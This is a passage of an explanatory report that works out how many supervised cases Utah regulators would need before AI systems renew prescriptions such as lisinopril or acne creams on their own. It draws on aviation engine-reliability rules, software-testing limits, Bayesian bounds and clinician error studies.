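| 120 minutes | 250,000 engine-hours worldwide | 0.05 at approval, and 0.02 once airlines have made the required corrections |
| 180 minutes | At least a year of flights at 120 minutes | 0.02 |
| More than 180 minutes | — | 0.01 |

A fleet at the 0.05 limit would have 12 or 13 shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours, enough for a useful estimate. The accident that regulators fear, the loss of both engines far from land, is too rare to count. They can estimate it from single shutdowns instead:

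1. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, one of the two engines stops in about 1 of every 3,125 eight-hour flights.
2. The chance that the other engine also stops during a three-hour diversion is about 1 in 16,700.
3. If the two failures are independent, both happen in about 1 of every 52 million flights.

Confirming that last figure directly would take more than 150 million flights without a double failure, while 250,000 engine-hours amount to about 15,600 flights. Defense Daily calculated that at the stricter rate of 0.01, a single shutdown occurs about once in 6,200 flights.

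The third step is the weak one, because contaminated fuel can stop both engines, as can a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both. Airlines and manufacturers therefore have to count shutdowns and also investigate them for common causes.

Under Appendix K, the FAA also lets experience with another aircraft reduce the required hours, but a significant part of the experience must come from the aircraft seeking approval. In 1994, the agency wrote special conditions for the Boeing 777 that let extensive testing replace years of service, provided the manufacturer met test requirements set beforehand. The aircraft entered service the following year with permission to fly routes up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport.

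The FAA can shorten the permitted distance if the engine shutdown rate across the worldwide fleet rises too high, and the manufacturer and airlines must find and correct the cause. The rate is a 12-month rolling average, so good results from earlier years do not offset a recent decline. In 2018, the FAA reduced the limit for some Boeing 787s from as much as 330 minutes of flying time to 140 after compressor blades cracked in one type of Rolls-Royce engine. If one engine failed, the other would have to work harder during a long diversion, which made a second failure more likely. The airlines could still fly these aircraft on shorter routes.

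### Why testing cannot confirm extremely reliable software

Software is harder to assess than engines because identical copies fail on the same input. Flight-control software often has a target of no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing could not confirm such a rate. By the rule of three, confirming it would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take one computer about 342,000 years, or 10,000 computers in parallel about 34 years.

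Developers had hoped to avoid this by having separate teams write several versions of a program and using the output that most versions agreed on. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours and their failures were independent, two would rarely fail together. Butler and Finelli replied that developers cannot assume independence, and that testing for it takes as long as testing the whole system. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 versions of one program and found that they failed together far more often than independence would predict. The same objection applies to the second language model that checks every conversation in Doctronic's pilot. If both models miss salt substitutes, the second check adds no protection for patients who use them.

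In another paper that year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini similarly showed that if an assessor begins with almost no knowledge of the failure rate, a system that has run for some time without failure has only about an even chance of running equally long again. With the flat prior described earlier, 250 clean renewals give a 50 percent chance that the next 250 will be clean. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes about 4,750 clean renewals.

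They also considered other evidence, such as good development practice, success with similar products and mathematical proofs about the program. This evidence could justify more confidence, but they found it too weak to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. Their argument was about such extreme targets, and testing on a few thousand realistic cases can still support a claim of one failure in 1,000 uses, the range relevant to many medical decisions.

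### Conservative Bayesian inference

*Conservative Bayesian inference* is a way to use earlier evidence without overstating its strength. As the earlier examples with Beta priors showed, the shape of a prior can change the result of an ordinary Bayesian analysis. In the conservative method, the assessor makes only one or two statements about the prior, then calculates the result using the least favourable distribution that fits them. Bishop, Littlewood and colleagues published an early version in 2011, and Xingyu Zhao, Strigini and others later applied it to driverless cars.

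Suppose a regulator wants to show that an AI makes at most 1 harmful decision in 1,000. From earlier tests, the regulator is 90 percent confident that the true rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000, and has no view about the remaining 10 percent. In the least favourable case, the AI has a 90 percent chance of a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 and a 10 percent chance of a rate just above 1 in 1,000. A rate slightly above the limit is the unacceptable one that is hardest to rule out. After n clean cases, the confidence that the AI meets the limit is at least

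θ(1 − ε)^n / (θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n)

where p is the limit of 1 in 1,000, ε is the better rate of 1 in 10,000, and θ is the earlier confidence of 90 percent.

| Earlier confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 | Confidence in at most 1 in 1,000 after 250 clean cases | Clean cases needed for 95 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 83% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 92% | 830 |
| 94% | 95% | 215 |

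Good earlier evidence can greatly reduce the number of cases needed, but 250 cases add only a few percentage points of confidence. They are enough only if the regulator was already about 94 percent confident in the much stricter rate. With weak earlier evidence, the method requires more than the 2,995 cases of the standard calculation.

By the same reasoning, someone who is already 90 percent confident that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate would need about 76 million miles without a death, instead of RAND's 275 million. Someone who is 50 percent confident would need about 300 million.

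The earlier confidence has to come from outside the method. If a company puts it at 94 percent because its engineers feel sure, the calculation gives a precise answer based on a guess. The formula also shares the rule of three's assumptions, including that cases are independent and that reviewers miss nothing.

Applying evidence from one version of the software to an update requires assuming that the update is no worse. If a regulator is 95 percent confident that the current version meets the limit and 90 percent confident that its replacement is no worse, these figures guarantee only 85 percent confidence that the new version meets the limit. Testing the new version on past cases and on new supervised ones could raise that figure.

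### Applying these methods to a few hundred renewals

The aviation calculation suggests how a small pilot could estimate a rare danger by counting a more common problem, missing blood tests. Suppose 250 patients ask for lisinopril, and the AI recommends renewal for 25 who turn out to have had no recent blood test. The rate of missing tests is then 10 percent, give or take four points. If 2.2 percent of the patients without a recent test have high potassium, as in the drug's trials, about 1 renewal in 450 would go to someone with undetected high potassium.

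As with two engines, the multiplication assumes that the steps are unrelated. People who skip blood tests may also have worse kidneys, which would make the true risk higher. The pilot program would have to test potassium in the patients who lack a recent result instead of using a figure from the trials.

A regulator could also require the AI to maintain the rate that earned its permission, as the FAA does with engines. Legion's pass mark rises from 98 to 99 percent agreement as supervision decreases, much as the FAA sets stricter limits on engine shutdown rates for longer routes. But a rolling average needs enough cases, and at Doctronic's current pace a 10 percent sample would include only about 80 a year. A single disagreement would then bring the agreement rate below 99 percent.

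ETOPS limits how long passengers might have to rely on one engine before they can land, and the limit is extended as the operating record builds. The comparable interval for a prescription renewal is how long a patient takes the tablets before someone could notice a mistake. An AI could begin with 30-day supplies for patients who agree to a blood test within that month. It could move to 90-day supplies once the tests showed that its renewals seldom went to people with high potassium. If that rate later rose, the regulator could return to 30 days without cutting off anyone's medication.

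## Deriving a threshold from the harm that would be accepted

Drug and aviation regulators choose a rate of harm first and then work out how much evidence it calls for. A regulator could derive a threshold for AI prescription renewals in the same way:

1. Define the harmful decision and its severity.
2. Find out how often clinicians make the same mistake.
3. Choose the highest acceptable rate and calculate how many cases it takes to test it.
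4. Compare the harm of waiting with the harm of releasing the AI too early.
5. Cap the number of patients at each stage, so that even the worst rate compatible with the data would injure few people.

The Utah Office of AI Policy says in its FAQ that it demands more evidence as the possible harm grows and becomes harder to undo. In October 2026, the American Medical Association, the largest US physicians' organisation, similarly recommended matching the rigour of a review to the consequences of failure, according to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. Neither organisation has used this principle to set a numerical threshold.

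### Defining the harmful decision

For lisinopril, a harmful decision could be a renewal for someone who is pregnant or whose potassium is above 6.0. A renewal without a recent blood test would be a *near miss* if the potassium turned out to be normal. The regulator should count near misses separately, because they are far more common than harmful decisions and most do no harm.

Some harms develop more slowly. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that Doctronic's AI can't measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, while a pharmacist can. A patient whose blood pressure is no longer under control may feel well for years, so failing to detect the problem needs to be defined as a separate error with its own limit.

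Severity ratings are more reliable when several people make them. In a 2013 study of English general practices, Avery, Serumaga and colleagues asked two family doctors, two pharmacists and a clinical pharmacologist to score each error from 0 (no risk of harm) to 10 (death). They averaged the five scores and called an error severe if the average was above 7. Prescribing penicillin to a patient with a recorded allergy to it was rated severe, and renewing a thyroid drug when the patient had missed a blood test was rated moderate. A pilot could use this scale to score errors by both the AI and physicians.

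### How often clinicians make the same mistake

The English study also provides a human baseline. Pharmacists searched a year of records for 1,777 randomly chosen patients at 15 practices, and a panel judged every suspected error. Of 6,048 prescribed items, 4.9 percent had an error in prescribing or monitoring, and 11 items, or 0.18 percent, had a severe one. Because there were only 11, the true rate of severe errors could plausibly be from 0.09 to 0.33 percent. The researchers found no patient who went to hospital or died because of an error, so the 0.18 percent measures dangerous decisions rather than injuries.

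It is a poor baseline for lisinopril, though. At least 8 of the 11 severe errors were prescriptions for warfarin, a blood thinner, written without a recent clotting test, and warfarin isn't on Doctronic's list. Two more involved recorded allergies and appear to have been new treatments. That leaves at most one severe error among 3,119 repeat prescriptions, a rate of 0.03 percent with an upper bound of 0.15 percent.

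After adjusting for other factors, Avery and colleagues found almost the same odds of an error in repeat prescriptions as in one-off ones. This weakens the argument in Doctronic's proposal that routine refills are lower-risk and so should be regulated more lightly.

The judges could also rate only what the records contained. The man with the salt substitute had his last blood test two years ago. The study required a yearly test for drugs like lisinopril, with a six-month grace period, so the judges would count his renewal as a monitoring error, but nobody would know that his potassium was 6.2.

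Monitoring errors affected 6.9 percent of the prescription items that needed blood tests. If 2.2 percent of those patients had high potassium, as in lisinopril's trials, about one in 660 renewals (0.15 percent) in ordinary care would be harmful. This estimate is rough because the trials counted potassium above 5.7, the 6.9 percent covers many drugs, and people who skip tests may be sicker than trial patients.

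Missed tests are also common in larger datasets. Medical Xpress (2015) describes a study led by Jill Stocks of about one million British patients at risk of a prescribing or monitoring error. Almost 12 percent had at least one warning sign of poor monitoring. That figure counts patients rather than prescriptions, so it can't replace the 6.9 percent. Utah would need to measure its own baseline, ideally by having the same panel review both ordinary and AI renewals.

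### A fixed limit or a comparison with clinicians

A regulator can set a fixed limit, such as 1 harmful renewal in 1,000, or require *non-inferiority*, which means showing that the AI is not worse than clinicians by more than a chosen margin. Non-inferiority requires two groups of patients instead of one, because the study has to measure the clinicians as well.

The size of a two-group study depends mainly on how rare the error is. To detect an AI that makes twice as many severe errors as the English doctors, a standard formula is

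n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (p1 × (1 − p1) + p2 × (1 − p2)) / (p2 − p1)²

Here p1 is the human rate of 0.18 percent and p2 is the doubled rate of 0.36 percent. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent risk of a false alarm in either direction, and 0.842 corresponds to 80 percent power. The result is about 13,000 cases in each group. On average, the clinicians would make 23 severe errors and the AI would make 47.

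| What the study should be able to do | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Detect an AI at 0.36 percent when clinicians are at 0.18 percent | About 13,000 in each group |
| Show that an AI as good as clinicians is not worse by 0.18 percentage points | About 7,000 to 8,000 in each group |
| Show that an AI at 0.18 percent is below a fixed limit of 0.36 percent | About 5,400 in one group, with at most 12 severe errors |

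The last two rows use one-sided 95 percent confidence and the same power. All three are far above anything in the Utah agreements.

The margin is the additional harm the regulator will accept. At 20,000 renewals a year, a margin of 0.18 percentage points allows up to 36 more severe errors a year than clinicians would make. A regulator who thinks that is too many can halve the margin, but the study then needs about four times as many cases.

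Non-inferiority avoids holding the AI to a standard that physicians themselves would fail, but an AI can pass while being as careless about blood tests as ordinary care. The human standard may also fall over time. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) summarises a JAMA article that warns of physicians losing skills as they rely on AI. If that happens, each new AI will have an easier comparison to pass, while a fixed limit would stay the same.

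For lisinopril, the regulator could combine the two approaches by using the estimated human rate of 0.15 percent as a fixed limit:

| Harmful renewals allowed | Renewals needed | Chance of passing if the AI's true rate is half the limit | Chance of passing if it is a fifth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 2,000 | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | About 3,160 | 31% | 75% |
| 2 | About 4,200 | 39% | 87% |

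In every row, an AI exactly at the limit would have a 5 percent chance of passing. The smallest test requires about 2,000 lisinopril renewals, eight times the Utah threshold, and an AI that is safer than ordinary care would often fail it. The study would also have to measure each patient's potassium.

### What waiting costs

Doctronic and Utah officials argue that delay also harms patients. According to the proposal attached to the Utah Office of AI Policy contract, all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least part of the county. The proposal also cites estimates that failure to take medication as prescribed costs $100 billion to $300 billion a year in direct health care spending. Co-founder Matt Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the company is "preventing gaps in care when the existing system is slow".

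The access problem is real, but the national cost estimate is a poor guide to this remedy's benefit. People also stop taking tablets because of side effects, price or forgetfulness, and easier renewal won't help most of them. Gerke and colleagues, in a New England Journal of Medicine article excerpted in Guts and Growth's *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah*, question whether the pilot targets a clinically meaningful problem.

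More importantly, patients can still get renewals during prior review. A longer supervised phase costs them only the time they wait for a physician's approval. It harms them if that wait is long enough for their tablets to run out. The regulator can compare two quantities:

harmful renewals stopped by review = AI's harmful rate × reviewer sensitivity

injuries caused by waiting = share of patients who run out × chance that running out causes serious injury

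Suppose 0.15 percent of the AI's renewals are harmful and reviewers catch half of those. The other figures below are also assumptions, because Utah has published no data on them.

| Patients who run out because of review | Lapses that cause serious injury | Injuries from waiting per 100,000 renewals | Harmful renewals stopped per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 75 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 75 |
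| 30% | 1 in 200 | 150 | 75 |

In the first two rows, prior review clearly does more good than harm. In the last row, physicians are so overloaded that patients would be safer without their review. Doctronic is unlikely to be near that point at 67 renewals a month, but it could reach it if demand grew faster than its staff.

Utah could find out by recording how many tablets patients have left when they apply and how long approval takes. But under the contract, Doctronic's benchmark for the time from request to pharmacy begins in Phase Three, long after prior review has ended. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy acknowledged in its status report that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

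Raising the threshold from 250 to 2,000 would cost a modest amount. It would add 1,750 reviews, and even if each cost $39, the price Doctronic charges patients for a video visit with a physician, the total would be about $68,000. The potassium tests would cost extra.

### Capping the number of patients at each stage

A regulator doesn't have to choose between prior review for everyone and release to everyone. It can decide how many harmful renewals it would tolerate in the worst case and limit the next stage accordingly:

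largest next stage = tolerable number of harmful renewals / upper bound

If the regulator would tolerate three harms in a stage, each stage can be as large as all the earlier ones combined, because the upper bound on the harm rate after n cases without harm is about 3/n.

| Clean lisinopril renewals so far | Upper bound | Largest next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.19% | About 250 |
| 500 | 0.60% | About 500 |
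| 1,000 | 0.30% | About 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | About 2,000 |

This makes it defensible to begin limited autonomous operation after 250 cases, provided that the second stage also stops at 250 and every patient in it has a prompt blood test. The original Doctronic contract instead allowed 1,000 patients in the second stage, about 12 of whom would receive a harmful renewal at the upper bound.

If reviewers or blood tests identify only half of the harmful renewals, each stage has to be half as large. A harmful renewal at any stage should stop the expansion until the regulator recalculates the bound. Three is an expected number, so the actual number could be four or five by chance.

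The AI would meet the limit of 0.15 percent after 2,000 clean renewals, all of them for lisinopril or drugs with the same risk. If it then handled 20,000 lisinopril renewals a year, the worst case would be about 30 harmful ones, roughly what ordinary care would produce by the same estimate. The regulator might reasonably accept that number, but it should say so publicly.

### The same calculation for an acne cream

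Nolla Health's AI prescribes creams and gels such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. Its chief executive, Luis Wenus, said some of these drugs are already sold without a prescription, according to HealthDay (2026). The typical bad decision would be to prescribe a cream that irritates the patient's skin. Pregnancy is a hard stop and needs to be analysed separately.

Human prescribers make many mistakes with skin products, but not necessarily dangerous ones. In the English study, the odds of an error were almost six times as high for skin prescriptions as for digestive system prescriptions. The published examples of minor errors include two steroid creams prescribed without instructions on how often to apply them. None of the ten severe errors the study describes involved a cream.

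A regulator could therefore accept a much higher rate of unsuitable prescriptions. If the limit is 3 percent, 100 clean cases are enough. That limit is 20 times the one for lisinopril, so thresholds of 100 and 2,000 cases are consistent if one renewal for a patient with dangerous potassium is as bad as 20 prescriptions for creams that cause irritation. Most people would probably consider the renewal worse, so 100 cases looks cautious.

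Waiting does little harm here either, so the main benefit of automation is its lower price. The app costs about $5 a month, while a dermatologist visit typically costs $150 to $300.

If the first 100 cases were clean, the worst case for the 400 patients in the second stage would be about 12 unsuitable prescriptions. But Nolla's pass mark of 95 percent allows five disagreements. If all five were unsuitable prescriptions, the upper bound would be 10 percent and the worst case would be 41. That may still be tolerable for dry or peeling skin, as long as patients know when to stop using the cream.

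One hundred cases are still too few to test the hard stops, which include pregnancy, breastfeeding, age under 18 and severe acne. The Utah Office of AI Policy expects companies to enforce such exclusions with fixed rules, which developers can test exhaustively without patients. If the form asks about pregnancy and the software blocks everyone who answers yes, the remaining danger is that a patient doesn't know she is pregnant or doesn't report it.

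### Positions on autonomous prescribing

Utah officials defend their approach as a way to learn in stages. In its April reply to the licensing board, the Utah Division of Professional Licensing called each agreement a controlled test of safety and governance. The best argument for this approach is that nobody can learn how patients answer an AI's questions without letting patients use it, and prior review makes the first stage fairly safe. The argument is weaker for later stages, because a test also needs a result that would count as failure, and Doctronic's contract doesn't specify one.

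The AMA says its delegates adopted policies in June 2026 that AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. Its October framework allows clinical authority to be "earned through evidence", with oversight changing as performance changes. A sound threshold could therefore satisfy the framework but not the June policies. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told the Los Angeles Times that an AI practising on its own should meet standards as high as those for humans, and doubted that any could.

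Others expect that doubt to become outdated quickly. A JAMA article summarised by Axios and co-written by the former White House adviser Zeke Emanuel argues that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks, including prescribing and managing chronic disease. It predicts that superior autonomous AI will be ready for some medical work by 2030. Even so, if a patient's potassium result is missing, better reasoning would not supply it.

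Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar, wrote in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that the pilot deserves analysis rather than outright dismissal, because many patients struggle to see a physician and many long-term prescriptions change little. She also told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that most of the drugs are low risk. She is concerned that permission for those drugs could lead to permission for much more. Under the five-step method, a riskier drug would need its own definition of harm and its own count.

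Mello's other main concern is accountability. Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for harm, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, and she says the courts have not settled who is responsible. In a partial response, the Utah Office of AI Policy now says that companies may not broadly disclaim liability and must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. Mello is also a member of the state's healthcare AI advisory group, according to the State of Utah.

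She points out a harm that a count of harmful renewals would miss. Physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for other checks. If the man with high blood pressure renews online for three years, he may miss a cancer screening or a diabetes test even though every renewal was correct. The state requires periodic visits, but to find out whether those visits work, it would have to compare the preventive care that AI users receive with that of similar patients who don't use the AI.

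Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, wants to license AI much as states license clinicians. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) argues that Utah has given software an authority that people earn through years of education, supervised training and examinations. He compares medical AI today to American medicine before 1910, when the Flexner Report exposed how uneven the quality of medical schools was and led to common standards. He thinks developers should, before deployment, measure risks such as made-up facts and excessive agreement with the patient.

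Penn LDI, the university's health policy institute, summarises the licensing proposal that Bressman published with three colleagues. An AI would pass national tests for each skill and then complete a supervised "residency" at accredited health systems. Its licence would specify which tasks it may perform, for which patients and with how much independence. The developer would rerun updated tests every year, and a board could put the AI on probation or revoke its licence.

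This would stop companies from negotiating a different standard in each state, and a shared residency could collect thousands of cases faster than one small pilot. But the summary gives no number of cases for the residency. Copying the numbers used in human training would not solve this, because most of them are based on custom. Utah's slides for the licensing board include a similar "digital residency" among the state's long-term ideas, so the state and its critic may agree more on the goal than on the order of the steps.

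### Harms too rare for any feasible count

Critics can object that this arithmetic doesn't help with the harms people fear most. To rule out a fatal error rate above 1 in 100,000 renewals, an AI would need about 300,000 cases without a fatal error, which would take 15 years at 20,000 renewals a year. If no realistic threshold can rule out such a rate, requiring 2,000 cases instead of 250 may seem pointless.

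Near misses can supply part of the evidence, as single engine shutdowns do in aviation. Suppose the AI renews lisinopril without a recent blood test in 5 of 250 cases, which puts the upper bound on that error at 4.2 percent. Investigators also recruit 300 lisinopril patients without a recent test and find dangerous potassium in 7 of them, for an upper bound of 4.3 percent. Multiplying the two bounds shows, with at least 90 percent confidence, that the AI renews the drug without a recent test for a patient with dangerous potassium in at most 0.18 percent of cases. Ruling out the same rate directly, at 95 percent confidence, would take about 1,660 renewals with a blood test each time and no such case found.

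The method also requires reviewers to report near misses consistently. The State of Utah's *AI in Clinical Medicine*, a set of slides for the licensing board, lists the lack of standard reporting for near misses and adverse events as a regulatory gap. If one reviewer records a missing test and another ignores it, the count of near misses used in the multiplication will be too low.

Earlier tests can reduce the number of supervised cases needed for dangers that testers can simulate. If the AI recognises a pregnancy in all 299 scripted conversations, the upper bound on its miss rate is 1 percent. If 1 in 200 lisinopril patients is pregnant and tells the AI, at most 1 renewal in 20,000 would go to such a patient by mistake. Showing this with supervised cases alone would take about 60,000 renewals without such a mistake. The 1-in-20,000 figure depends on how closely the scripts resemble real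 conversations.

Exposure caps limit the harm from a rare error, although they cannot be used to measure its rate. With a cap of 2,000 patients, an error that kills 1 in 100,000 has a 2 percent chance of killing anyone. At 2 million renewals a year, it would kill about 20 people annually.

These methods answer much of the objection when the danger is known, such as high potassium or pregnancy. They work less well for a failure that nobody has imagined, because nobody can count its near misses or write a script for it. Caps and monitoring are then the main protection, and a regulator should raise the cap only as fast as the monitoring can detect a new kind of injury.
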